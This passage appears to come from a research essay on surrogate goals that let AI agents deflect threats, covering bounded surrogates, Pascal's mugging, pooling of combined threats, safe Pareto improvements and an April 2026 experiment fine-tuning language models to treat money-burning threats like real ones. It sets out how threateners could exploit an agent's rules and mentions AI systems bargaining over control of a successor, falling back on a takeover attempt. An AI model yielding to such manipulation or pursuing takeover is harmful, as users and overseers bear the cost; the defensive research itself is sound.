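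Money burning satisfies this rule more directly. Oesterheld and colleagues leave the cost blank in their test scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens a restaurant owner who won't buy a listing in its business directory. They fill in the same figure for what the company would spend on spreading rumours about him and for how much of its own money it would burn, so the company can make the surrogate threat as small or as large as the threat it replaces.

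### Paying more to avoid a harmless sphere

Alice can die only once, so before she adopted the surrogate, a threat against her life had a limit. If the surrogate's disvalue has no ceiling, that limit disappears, and so does the limit on how much Bob can demand.

Suppose Bob demands as much as he can, up to the 150 that Alice has. She gives in nine times out of ten to a threat that covers the demand, and he carries out half of the threats she refuses. The table gives her average loss per threat for each original goal. In the second row, Bob can also harm people she cares about, without limit, and each further unit of that harm costs him 0.30.

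| What Bob can do to the original goal | No surrogate | Binary surrogate | Continuous surrogate with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Alice and nothing worse | 50 | 104 | 135 |
| Harm without limit | 150 | 144 | 135 |

In the first row, the surrogate with no ceiling fully protects Alice's life but makes her much worse off, because she gives up everything she has to stop a piece of metal from being made. In the second row, Bob could already demand everything, so the surrogate doesn't increase what she concedes, and it spares her the harm from threats he carries out. Baumann worries mainly about cases of the second kind, in which escalating threats could lead to enormous disvalue.

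The result in the first row also depends on what Bob wants. If he wants one particular thing that is worth 40 to Alice, being able to make a bigger sphere doesn't lead him to ask for more, so the surrogate still leaves her slightly better off.

Readers on Baumann's website suggested two ways to limit the surrogate. One reader suggested keeping the value of each number of spheres within a fixed interval, to restrict how far the agent could change it. Another suggested choosing a surrogate that is about as hard for a threatener to violate as the things we disvalue most. The second reader was responding to the worry that an agent might end its own existence to avoid spheres. With such a surrogate, the agent would end its existence roughly only when its designers' real preferences also favoured this.

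When the original harm has a limit, however, a separate surrogate can't solve both problems, whatever its ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, Bob can't get more by threatening the sphere than he could by threatening Alice's life, but he can threaten both, for a total disvalue of 200. With a ceiling of 300, he never needs to threaten her life, but he can demand 150, where previously he could demand only 50.

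### Tiny chances of enormous spheres

An unbounded surrogate also exposes Alice to threats that Bob almost certainly can't carry out. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, 3^^3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

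The stranger is surely lying, but an agent that multiplies probabilities by stakes still has to estimate the chance that the threat is real. Solomonoff induction, a common way of assigning probabilities, gives less weight to hypotheses that need longer computer programs to describe them. It doesn't penalise a hypothesis for involving many people. Since a very short program can describe 3^^^^3, the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worries that a joker could use such a threat to override everything else in an AI system's calculations.

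The same kind of threat would work on Alice if she had an unbounded surrogate. Bob could say that he controls an asteroid made of platinum, or a galaxy full of them. If her original goal *U* had a lower limit, as it does when the worst that can happen to her is death, she was safe from such threats until she added an unbounded *V*, which made the sum unbounded. Because the surrogate has to be public to deflect threats, anyone can exploit this weakness. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that if he took such unlikely threats seriously, anyone could control him by making unfounded claims with big enough numbers.

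Alice might believe Bob less as his claims grow. If she thinks there is a one-in-two chance that he would make a 200-unit sphere and a one-in-eight chance that he would make a 400-unit sphere, the larger threat has a leverage of only 50, compared with 100 for the smaller one. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which the philosopher Blaise Pascal at first reasons this way. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he makes a promise instead of a threat. If Pascal hands over the 10 livres in his wallet, the mugger will return the next day with many times that amount. Pascal thinks there may be a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting 100 livres, but a much lower chance of getting 20,000, because he doubts that the man has that much money.

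The mugger then claims to have magic powers, so his wealth no longer matters. Pascal gives him one chance in 10 quadrillion of having such powers and keeping his promise. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal values each extra day as much as the last, so he expects to gain nearly 100 days, and he hands over the wallet. Every amount the mugger promises is finite. If Alice gave the same probability to a threat of 1,000 quadrillion units, Bob would have a leverage of 100 over her, even if he owned no platinum. He would have the same leverage if he threatened to make a 200-unit sphere and she thought he had an even chance of making it.

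Mathematical results suggest that this problem is hard to avoid for an idealised agent that considers every hypothesis a computer could describe. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, with probabilities of this kind, a computable utility function has a well-defined expected value if and only if it is bounded. If it is unbounded, some sequence of hypotheses has utilities that grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the sum doesn't converge. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that agents can't use expected utility to choose between policies if their utility is a computable, unbounded function of what they perceive. De Blanc considers several solutions, including an uncomputable utility function and a smaller set of hypotheses, and says that a bounded utility function may be the simplest.

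Alice needn't be an agent of that kind. In the LessWrong discussion of *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, one contributor argues that most of the trouble comes from utilities that grow too fast relative to their probabilities. Unbounded utility seems acceptable to them if extremely good and bad events are sufficiently unlikely. The probability Alice assigns to a sphere would therefore have to fall faster than its disvalue rises. A designer would find it hard to guarantee this for every sphere Bob might describe and every story he might tell about where he got the platinum.

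*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that committing in advance to ignore blackmail defeats the original form of the mugging, but this doesn't help against Bostrom's version, which uses promises. Alice can't use this defence, because the surrogate deflects threats only if she still gives in to some of them. If she also dislikes spheres that nobody has threatened to make, she is vulnerable to promises too. Bob could offer, for a fee, to prevent an enormous sphere that somebody else might make. She might even spend everything she has on platinum mines to lower a tiny risk of such a sphere, which would violate Baumann's non-interference requirement.

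Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, describes the general attitude behind such choices, which he calls *Negative Fanaticism*. On this view, for any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite loss such that you should accept the first loss for certain to avoid that probability of the second. He mentions that you can reject this by holding that value is bounded or by treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and that all the consistent views are very strange.

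Alice could take the second route and ignore any threat that she thinks has less than a one-in-a-million chance of coming true. This stops Bostrom's mugger, whose threat is far less likely than that. But if Bob persuaded her that his chance was slightly better than one in a million, he could still get unlimited leverage by naming a large enough sphere. A ceiling on *V* is more reliable. With a ceiling of 300, a one-in-a-million threat has a leverage of at most 0.0003, whatever he claims to control.

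Philosophers have good reasons to be wary of capping the value of things that really matter. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly lower chance of a hundred, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 trades your chance of getting anything is less than one in 10²¹. They show that any theory that ranks such prospects must have one of three unattractive features. It can be *reckless*, implying that any sure thing is worth giving up for a tiny chance of something enormous. It can be *timid*, implying that it is sometimes worth refusing an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then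 A is better than C. Someone who maximises expected value is reckless exactly when they place no upper limit on value.

The same choice arises for bad outcomes, and Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get. Each additional year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad than the one before. An agent whose disvalue stopped growing at some level would neglect any suffering beyond it.

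This objection is weak against a ceiling on a surrogate goal, because nobody suffers when Bob makes a sphere. If Alice stops caring about spheres beyond a certain weight, she neglects nothing that mattered to her originally. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) objects that bounding utility requires us to change our values, even in finite cases, but Alice has already decided to invent this part of her values, so she can choose its shape. She can leave *U* as it is and bound only *V*. If she sets the ceiling too low, however, Bob may include her life in larger threats.

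The designer should also leave the AI system in no doubt that the surrogate's disvalue has a ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas argue that agents who use expected utility to weigh competing theories of value become reckless if they have any confidence in a reckless theory. An AI system that handles doubt about the ceiling in the same way could therefore act as if there were no ceiling.

### When the platinum or the money runs out

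A surrogate's disvalue may have no ceiling in Alice's utility function but still have one in practice, because Bob can only get so much platinum. If the available metal is enough for only 120 units, he has to include her life in any larger threat, as with the binary sphere. He may reach that point sooner if his purchases drive up the price, because once the next unit costs him more than 0.30, he prefers to threaten her life even though there is still platinum for sale.

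A shortage of money has a different effect if Bob needs the same money to violate either goal. Suppose he has 50 to spend, burning money costs him 0.25 per unit of disvalue, and killing Alice would use up 30. If he burns all 50, he creates 200 units of disvalue. If he kills her and burns the remaining 20, he creates only 180. He therefore does best by threatening only the surrogate, even at the limit of his budget. But if killing Alice carries a risk of prison instead of using up money, he can burn all 50 and kill her too, for a total of 300. A poor threatener with little fear of prison therefore has a reason to threaten both goals, no matter how smoothly the disvalue rises.

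The surrogate violation must also stay harmless at any size Bob might reach. One sphere hurts nobody, but if he bought up most of the world's platinum, manufacturers might be unable to make cancer drugs that contain it, and Alice's relatives might need those drugs. The orthogonality she checked for a single sphere may therefore fail for a very large one. This is another reason for her to set a ceiling, or to choose a surrogate that uses little of anything people need.

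### Armstrong's cut-off

Stuart Armstrong's *Change utility, reduce extortion* proposes almost the opposite change. Baumann adds a new source of disvalue with no limit, while Armstrong limits the disvalue of the original goal. His example is a friendly AI (one that pursues what we want) with an unbounded utility function. Another AI could threaten it with unlimited disutility, which would give the threatener much leverage and could end very badly if the threatener carried out the threat.

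Armstrong's remedy, which he describes as a crude hack, is to find a level of utility below which the world would never realistically fall unless some AI deliberately arranged it. Incompetence or indifference would not be enough. Call this level *L*. The friendly AI then scores every outcome below *L* as if it were exactly at *L*:

max(*U*, *L*)

This should make little difference to its ordinary behaviour, because outcomes worse than *L* almost never happen by chance. But an extortionist gains nothing by threatening anything worse than *L*.

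For example, suppose Bob could do 1,000 units of harm to Alice's original goal and would carry out half of the threats she refuses. She expects to lose 500 units by refusing, so he can demand up to 500 units' worth of her resources. If she adopts Armstrong's cut-off and stops counting losses beyond 100, she will refuse any demand above 50, and Bob has no reason to do more than 100 units of harm when he carries out any one threat. With Baumann's continuous surrogate and a high enough ceiling, Bob could still demand 500, but carrying out the threat would do no harm by her original goal.

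With the cut-off, Bob still aims at something that matters to Alice. She also becomes indifferent to everything below *L*, so if she ends up there, she has no reason to stop things from getting worse. For anyone who finds this unacceptable, Armstrong offers a second version, in which the AI counts *L* itself as the worst possible outcome but still ranks the outcomes below it correctly among themselves. An extortionist who wants the most disvalue would then aim for exactly *L*. Like a surrogate goal, this gives the threatener a less harmful target, though the target is still very bad.

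Readers of Armstrong's post noticed that an extortionist could also threaten to limit or remove high utility. If utility has no upper limit, the extortionist could threaten to stop it from ever rising past a certain point, and being deprived of unlimited gains may be as bad as unlimited punishment. Or it could wait until the friendly AI had reached very high utility and threaten to take it all away. An upper limit would help, but Armstrong doesn't want one, because it would almost guarantee that we never get the best outcomes. A surrogate goal has no upside, so Alice can bound it without giving up the best outcomes.

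Baumann mentions Armstrong's proposal and leaves the comparison to future research. One difference is that the cut-off is threatener-hostile, so threateners may punish Alice for it. Baumann suggests introducing a surrogate goal before trying hostile measures, so that the surrogate goal also deflects this punishment.

Alice could also combine the two ideas by placing a single floor under the total, scoring outcomes by max(*U* + *V*, *L*). Suppose the floor is at a loss of 100, the same as her death, and the sphere costs Bob 0.25 per unit. He can reach the floor with a sphere for 25 or by killing her for 30. Doing both would cost more without lowering her score any further. He can demand just under 50, as he could before she had a surrogate, and he threatens only the sphere. If she again refuses one threat in ten, her average loss by her original goal falls from 50 to 45. Unlike separate limits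 on the two goals, the shared floor both keeps demands at their old level and removes his reason to add her life to the threat.

But the shared floor is dangerous once Bob has carried out a threat. Armstrong's cut-off is meant to be so low that the AI hardly ever reaches it, whereas Alice reaches this floor whenever Bob makes a large enough sphere. She would then have no reason to avoid being killed. She could instead stop counting a sphere once it exists, so that she cares about her own life again, but Bob could then come back and threaten her life.

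## Deciding how the agent answers a combined threat

Except in the version with a shared floor, Alice has so far answered combined threats by adding the disvalues of the two goals, as Baumann's formula *U′* = *U* + *V* implies. Adding them can give Bob a reason to threaten both goals, even when he could get everything he wants by threatening the surrogate alone.

### How adding rewards a combined threat

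Suppose that if Bob spends *m* units of money on attack advertisements, he does 10√*m* of harm to Alice's business. Each further unit does less harm than the last, because the first advertisements reach the customers who are easiest to put off. Alice's surrogate goal is that Bob shouldn't burn his own money, and she counts his burning *m* units as just as bad as his spending *m* units on advertisements.

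If Bob has 100 units of money, he can threaten a disvalue of 100 by spending it all on advertisements or by burning it all. If he instead threatens to spend 50 on advertisements and burn the other 50, each half counts for about 71, for a total of about 141. Alice expects him to carry out half of the threats she refuses, so he can demand almost 71 with the combined threat, compared with almost 50 with either threat alone.

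Spending 25 on advertisements counts as a disvalue of 50, and so does burning 25, so Bob can also make his old threat of a disvalue of 100 with only 50 units of money. In the earlier model, he threatened both goals only when he wanted more than the surrogate could support. Here, even a threatener who wants one small thing saves money by including the advertisements.

Bob gains by splitting his money because each kind of spending has diminishing returns. Once he has committed 50 to advertisements, another 50 would add only 29, but burning the same amount adds 71 because he hasn't burned anything yet. If harm rose in proportion to money, he would gain nothing by splitting it, and he would lose if he needed a minimum amount to do any harm, for example to bribe an official who won't act for less than 80.

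Caring more about the surrogate doesn't solve this. If Alice counts burned money double, Bob creates the most disvalue for her by burning 80 and spending 20 on advertisements. If she counts it triple, he still spends 10 on advertisements. His leverage also grows as she gives burned money more weight, and is more than twice its original size when she counts it double.

### Pooling the money or discounting the harm

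Alice's agent could instead add up all the money Bob says he will spend or burn and calculate how much harm he could have done by spending it all on advertisements. With 100 units, the harm is 100 however he divides them. This extends the aim of Oesterheld and colleagues, who want an agent to respond to a threat to burn $100 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on harming its user.

The agent can also discount the part of the threat that concerns the original goal. When adding, it could, for instance, count the harm from advertisements at half its real size. When pooling, it could count each unit spent on advertisements as 0.9 units.

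The table compares these rules when Bob knows about the surrogate goal, has 100 units of money and demands as much as he can. Alice gives in nine times out of ten to a threat that covers the demand. The last column shows her average loss per threat, measured by her original goal. Without a surrogate goal, this loss would be 50.

| How the agent counts | All on advertisements | All burned | Half and half | Bob's best choice | Alice's average loss |
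|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds | 100 | 100 | 141 | Splits evenly | 67 |
| Adds, with harm at half | 50 | 100 | 106 | Burns 80, advertises with 20 | 53 |
| Pools | 100 | 100 | 100 | Indifferent | 45 to 50 |
| Pools, with advertisements at 0.9 | 95 | 100 | 97 | Burns everything | 45 |

Adding leaves Alice worse off than having no surrogate goal. It is threatener-friendly, since Bob can demand more with the same money. Adding with a discount still leaves her slightly worse off. Bob still spends something on advertisements, because the first few units do so much harm that they are worth buying even when only half the harm counts.

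Suppose Bob has never heard of the surrogate goal and threatens to spend all 100 on advertisements. If the agent adds or pools without a discount, it responds as it would have before. If it counts the harm from advertisements at half, it refuses any demand above 25, although Alice would once have given in to anything below 50. With the milder discount, it refuses demands above 47. If Bob asks for 49, Alice's average loss hardly changes, but all of it now comes from advertisements he actually runs, whereas most of it used to come from concessions.

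So pooling without a discount is the only one of these rules that is threatener-neutral towards both kinds of threatener. It also works when the return on spending rises, because the agent always considers what spending the whole sum would have achieved.

The agent could also apply the discount only to combined threats. It would fully count a threat to advertise or to burn money if Bob made it alone, but if he made both at once, it would ignore the advertisements. Splitting his money evenly would then get him 71 instead of 100. This doesn't weaken any threat he could have made before Alice had a surrogate goal, so he has less reason to object. But if Bob threatens both only because he doubts that the surrogate is genuine, the agent may refuse him when it should have given in, and he may then run the advertisements.

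### Where pooling goes wrong

Pooling becomes dangerous if it affects what Alice cares about after Bob has carried out a threat. Suppose he has burned 50 and now threatens to spend 50 on advertisements. If her agent keeps a running total, it counts the advertisements as only 29 units of harm, although they would do 71. If the agent starts again from zero after each threat, it counts them correctly, but Bob can then reach a total of 141 by making two threats in a row. The designer has to choose between these problems, and undercounting real harm seems worse.

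It helps to use pooling only for answering threats and leave the agent's other preferences alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent can deflect threats without changing its preferences broadly. It only needs a policy that makes it as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to a comparable threat against its original goal. Alice's agent could pool when deciding whether to give in, and still use the real harm when deciding how much to spend on protecting her business.

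Pooling is also harder when the agent can do more than give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a target who answers negative advertisements with a positive campaign, and say it is unclear what the equivalent response to a surrogate threat would be. If Bob threatens to spend 50 on advertisements and burn 50, an agent that pools might plan a campaign big enough to answer 100 units of advertisements, half of which would be wasted. If it plans a smaller campaign, it no longer responds as it would to an ordinary threat.

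### Breaking the tie

If Alice's agent pools without a discount, Bob has no reason either to include the advertisements in his threat or to leave them out. Oesterheld and colleagues noted the same indifference with their own agent. To address it, they suggest committing the agent to be slightly or much less likely to give in to threats against the original goal. They think the main drawback is that a threatener may ignore the surrogate, for instance out of incompetence, and the agent would then respond differently from how its owner would have wanted.

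An invented example shows why it is safer to make the agent give in to original threats slightly less often than much less often. Suppose Alice's agent gives in to 90% of threats and Bob carries out half of those it refuses. Threateners who know about the surrogate goal and are indifferent between the two goals target the original half the time. If the agent gives in to only 88% of original threats, all of these threateners switch to the surrogate, but those who don't know about it carry out 6% of their threats instead of 5%. Total harm falls if fewer than about 71% of threateners are ignorant of the surrogate. If the agent gives in to only half of original threats, ignorant threateners carry out 25% of them, and total harm falls only if fewer than about 11% of threateners are ignorant.

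To choose the size of the reduction, Alice therefore has to guess who will threaten her and what they know. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, one advantage of surrogate goals is that the target doesn't have to assess whether the other side will, or should, make a threat. Any reduction gives up some of that advantage, though a very small one gives up little.

### Punishment for hostile rules

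A discount may also provoke threateners who lose from it to punish Alice by attacking her original goal, a risk that Baumann associates with all threatener-hostile changes. If Bob knows about the surrogate goal and can afford to burn money, he loses nothing from a discount on the original goal, because he can still threaten 100 by burning. If he has never heard of the surrogate goal, he gets less from his threats but doesn't know there is a rule to punish. The danger comes mainly from threateners who understand the rule but can't easily use the surrogate. For example, a rival who has already paid for advertising space could attack Alice at no further cost, but would have to find new money to burn.

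Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, give reasons to take such punishment seriously. They argue that a player who commits first often can't assume the others will adapt to the commitment, and has to consider a hostile response if it forces an unfair result on them. Their main example is the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept almost any offer, but in experiments people often end up with an equal split. Players may also want a reputation for resisting coercion, whereas they benefit from a reputation for accepting changes that leave everyone better off.

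Baumann doesn't consider this a decisive argument against hostile measures. He thinks it might be valuable to commit strongly to never giving in, or to care about punishing extortionists for its own sake. He advises adopting the surrogate goal first, so that it deflects the punishment too. But this doesn't fully work if Alice's agent pools without a discount, because a threatener who wants to punish her for adding a discount would then be indifferent between burning money and running advertisements. She needs some other way to break the tie before she can rely on the surrogate goal to deflect the punishment.

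### What makes an improvement safe

Oesterheld and Conitzer's formal model of safe Pareto improvements shows more exactly what a combined threat can undermine. In the model, each player has a representative, such as a lawyer or an AI agent, play the game for them. The players trust their representatives to play well but can't predict what they will do. The players can forbid some actions and tell the representatives to score outcomes differently from how the players themselves would. New instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if every player is certain to do at least as well, by their own original standards, as under the default instructions.

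In their opening example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand it or hold back, and can raise an army or not. A country does better with an army whatever the other does, so by default both raise one, and if both also demand the desert, they go to war. The countries could instead tell their representatives to send only their leaders, and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as a war. If the representatives would have gone to war before, the leaders now clash without a war.

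The argument needs two assumptions about the representatives, both from Oesterheld and Conitzer. The first is that representatives never choose a *strictly dominated* action, and that deleting such an action doesn't affect how they play what is left. An action is strictly dominated if some other action is better for the player whatever the other side does. The second is that once no such actions remain, representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if you can turn one into the other by renaming the actions and, for each player, multiplying all payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them.

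To show that the assumptions are compatible, they imagine that each representative owns a book with one page for every possible structure. The representative deletes the dominated actions, finds the matching page and makes the move it recommends. It is enough that he would use the same page for both games, and nobody else needs to know what is in the book.

The assumption about dominated actions becomes doubtful if representatives can make further commitments or play the same game repeatedly. A robber who expects to meet many travellers might make a threat that is worse for him today in order to frighten the other travellers.

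### The blackmail game

Kovařík's 2021 report applies this model to a robber who can use a real gun or a water gun. Bob can commit to shooting if Alice refuses, or he can bluff. In each cell of the table, the figures before the arrow are the payoffs with a real gun, Alice's first. The representatives act on these figures even when they use a water gun, and the figures after the arrow are what Alice and Bob actually get in that case.

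| | Bob threatens and commits | Bob bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Alice ignores the threat | −100, −20 → −1, −1 | 0, −3 → 0, 0 |
| Alice gives in | −10, 10 → −10, 10 | −10, 7 → −10, 10 |

(Kovařík's table for the improved game has −5 where the original has −3, which makes no difference here.)

The original game has two outcomes in which neither side would want to change its choice alone. In one, Bob commits and Alice gives in; in the other, Bob bluffs and Alice ignores him. If each expects the outcome they prefer, Bob commits, Alice ignores him, and he shoots her. The water gun changes the payoffs for this result from (−100, −20) to (−1, −1), and nobody does worse in any other cell. The change is safe because the representatives act on the same figures in both games and so should make the same choices.

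Bob's cooperation is necessary because firing a water gun really lowers his payoff by 1, but his representative has to act as if it lowered it by 20. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe how two players could arrange this. Each publicly instructs their representative to play the new game if the other player's instruction is identical, and otherwise to make a hostile move. In the desert example, the hostile move is to send the army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can reach every safe Pareto improvement through instructions like these without either wanting to deviate. The proof requires each player's default payoff to be at least the lowest payoff the other could hold them to, because a player whose default payoff was lower than that would have nothing to fear from deviating.

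### Adding the option to threaten both

Suppose Bob's representative can threaten Alice with both the water gun and the real gun. If the agreement forbids real guns in any combination, it rules out this option and the table still applies. But if it only forbids replacing the water gun with a real one, the representative could still use both.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study improvements that rest on promises, where others can tell from observing the game if a promise is broken. One kind, which they call disarmament, is a promise not to take certain actions. Bob's promise never to threaten anyone with a real gun might qualify, because Alice would notice if he broke it, but he could still carry a loaded rifle without mentioning it.

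If Bob has promised nothing about combined threats, the result depends on how Alice's representative counts them. Suppose the 10 in the table is the money in Alice's purse, and she also owns a house worth 120 to each of them. Being shot counts for 100, so by default Bob can't get the house by threatening her. The next table shows the figures the representatives act on if Bob makes both threats and commits to them. Under pooling, Alice's representative counts both guns together as 100, because Bob could have put the same effort into ordinary harm and still killed her only once.

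| What Bob demands | How Alice's side counts both guns | Alice ignores all threats | Alice gives in to large enough threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house | Adds, 200 | −200, −40 | −120, 120 |
| The house | Pools, 100 | −100, −40 | −100, −40 |
| The purse | Pools, 100 | −100, −40 | −10, 10 |
| The purse | Pools, and refuses 1% of combined threats | −100, −40 | −10.9, 9.5 |

If Bob threatens Alice with only the water gun to get her purse, he gets −20 if she ignores him and 10 if she gives in. Under the adding rule, he could get 120 by making both threats together, so no other action strictly dominates the combined threat, and his representative may use it. The original game has no counterpart to this option, so the assumption about games of the same structure no longer applies. Nobody can show that the change is safe, and if Alice refuses, Bob really does shoot her.

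The option of a combined threat might even lead Bob's representative to drop the harmless one. If he threatened both one time in ten and bluffed with the water gun otherwise, he would expect −6.7 if Alice ignored threats and 18.3 if she gave in. In both cases he would do better than by committing to the water-gun threat. Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumption doesn't remove actions that are worse only than a mixture of others, but they note that a version that removes them would also be consistent.

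With pooling, the demand for the house fails whatever Alice's general policy is. Bob gets −40 either way, so the water-gun threat strictly dominates the combined threat for the house, and his representative never uses that combined threat. The demand for the purse is harder to rule out. The combined threat is worse for Bob than the water-gun threat if Alice ignores him, but if she gives in, he gets 10 with either threat. The water-gun threat therefore only weakly dominates the combined threat.

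This small gap matters because Oesterheld and Conitzer show that they can't extend their assumption to weakly dominated actions. In some games, the outcome that is left depends on the order in which you delete such actions. If representatives never chose a weakly dominated action, two different orders of deletion could each rule out the other's result, leaving the representatives with nothing to play. Alice therefore has to break the tie for the proof to work. If she refuses even 1% of the combined threats she would otherwise accept, Bob's expected payoff from threatening both is only 9.5, and his representative drops the option.

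The blackmail game has a similar weakness in its starting point. Kovařík assumes that by default, Bob never makes water-gun threats and Alice never gives in to them. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from strict dominance, because as long as Bob uses a real gun, Alice does no worse by giving in to every gun than by giving in only to real ones.

### When only Alice changes

Baumann's Alice adopts her surrogate goal without any promise from Bob. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an improvement *unilateral* if only one player has to change their representative's instructions. A surrogate goal is a unilateral improvement only if the surrogate threat strictly dominates both the real-gun threat and the combined threat.

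Kovařík's water gun works only if Bob cooperates. If his representative acts on how little Bob would really lose by firing it, committing to shoot has almost no downside, and the game has a different structure from the original. Alice needs a surrogate that would hurt Bob about as much to carry out as shooting her would, such as burning the equivalent of 20.

The remaining differences must favour the surrogate both when Alice ignores the threat and when she gives in. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a cost ratio that makes surrogate threats slightly easier to carry out, but this helps Bob only if Alice ignores the threat. Making the agent slightly less willing to give in to original threats matters only if she would otherwise have given in. Alice could use both, but the figures for the surrogate game would then no longer match the original exactly. The center calls a surrogate goal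 an approximate safe Pareto improvement.

An exact match is possible if the surrogate saves Bob the same small amount in every outcome. Suppose preparing a surrogate threat saves him 0.1 compared with obtaining a real gun, whether he then commits or bluffs. All his payoffs rise by 0.1, which leaves the structure unchanged, and each surrogate threat strictly dominates the matching threat with a real gun. If Alice's agent pools, a surrogate threat also strictly dominates a combined threat, which still requires a real gun. Alice doesn't need a discount that could hurt her when she meets an ignorant threatener. The drawback is that threats become slightly more attractive. The saving also disappears if Bob already carries a gun for another reason, like the robbers who needed real guns to deal with the guards.

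A realistic game would have many more options than these tables, since Bob can vary both parts of his threat and the size of his demand. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement under their two assumptions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2025) studies the more general problem of inferring safe improvements from constraints that each link two games. Alice may do better with a simple rule such as pooling, which she can check without listing every combination.

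### Renegotiating after a refusal

The definitions in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda don't cover combined threats. The agenda defines a surrogate threat as one that would not damage the target's original goal, and requires the target to respond to it as it would to a comparable threat against that goal. A threat against both goals fits neither description, so an agent could fully meet the requirement and still add the disvalues of the two harms when it faces a combined threat.

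*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, 2024) studies a different mechanism that doesn't depend on what kind of threat Bob makes. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. A *renegotiation* program bargains exactly as it otherwise would, but if bargaining fails, it proposes a less harmful outcome, which both sides accept if their proposals match. In the center's example, one AI system demands half of the influence over a successor's values, and another demands 80% and would otherwise trigger a doomsday device. If both use renegotiation programs and bargaining fails, they might fall back on trying to take over without the device.

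Alice and Bob could likewise agree that if she refuses, he burns money instead of carrying out his threat. This would cover a combined threat as easily as an original one, because the agreement changes what happens after she refuses. Under DiGiovanni's assumptions, the players can ensure that neither is worse off than if that player had fully conceded to the other's demand. If Bob threatens to fire both guns and demands the purse, Alice would lose at most 10 instead of being shot.

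DiGiovanni also proves that renegotiation doesn't guarantee anything better than this bound, and for large demands the bound is of little use. If Bob demands the house, Alice is guaranteed only that she will lose no more than 120, and a loss of 120 is worse for her than being shot. Renegotiation therefore works better if her agent also pools, since Bob then has no reason to demand the house.

The result also requires the players to expect that someone who declines to renegotiate won't bargain harder against those who are willing to renegotiate, and to commit to their programs independently of each other. Threats often break the second condition, because the threatener commits first and makes sure his target knows it. The center says that in unpublished work, the main argument doesn't seem to depend on independent commitments, but that it still has to check this more precisely.

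## Building the surrogate into a language model agent and testing it

A designer can write down a rule such as pooling, but a language model won't necessarily follow it. In a study published in April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a threat to spend the same sum on harming the user. They knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals.

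### Getting a default worth copying

An agent with this surrogate goal should give in to money-burning threats as often as it gave in to ordinary threats before it had the goal. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore needed models that already responded sensibly to threats. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which makes a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect this is because models see very few pointless threats in training. Someone in a story who threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread probably has some reason to think the other person would mind.

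They dealt with both problems by writing a long default prompt, the instructions a model reads before it sees the threat. The model has to act only for its user, maximise expected utility, give in to highly effective threats, and ignore threats that are empty, impossible, harmless or too small. In the prompt's examples of each kind, a manufacturer should ignore a protester who threatens to stop watering his houseplants unless it drops a product, but a parent should pay a kidnapper $50,000 if they can afford it. The models' default behaviour in the study therefore comes partly from these instructions, and a company's own agent might bargain quite differently.

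### Four ways to add the surrogate

The simplest method adds another prompt containing an explanation of surrogate goals, the rule for burned money and about two dozen labelled examples. "I'll burn my money if you don't do as I say" counts as a surrogate threat, but "I am burning my money in front of you" doesn't, because it makes no demand.

The second method has three steps, each run in a separate context that contains only the information needed for that step. The model first checks whether someone in the text threatens to burn their own banknotes. If so, it rewrites the text so that the threatener makes a more ordinary threat at the same cost. In one example, an author who wants a bigger promotion budget threatens to burn $500,000, and the rewritten author threatens to leave the publisher, which would cost him $500,000. In the last step, the model answers the rewritten text using the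 default prompt. This context doesn't include the original threat, so the harmlessness of that threat can't affect the answer.

The third method is the same except that Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tune the model that does the rewriting, meaning they train it further on examples. They used 71 scenarios for training and 30 for testing.

The fourth method fine-tunes the model to respond to the threat directly, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. In one version, Oesterheld and colleagues took GPT-3.5's own answers to ordinary threats and trained it to give those answers to the matching money-burning threats. The model learned to answer a threat to burn money with reasoning about, for example, damaging rumours. In two other versions, the answers came from the stronger GPT-4, and they discarded surplus answers until the share that gave in to the threat matched the default. GPT-3.5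 did better when trained on its own answers than when trained the same way on GPT-4's.

### What they measured

GPT-4 wrote the 101 scenarios, and people checked each one twice and corrected most of them. Every scenario has three versions. In one the threatener threatens ordinary harm, in another to burn the same amount of money, and in the third to do something irrelevant, such as spend it on pineapple pizzas. Oesterheld and colleagues had the model answer each version 20 times to estimate how often it gave in.

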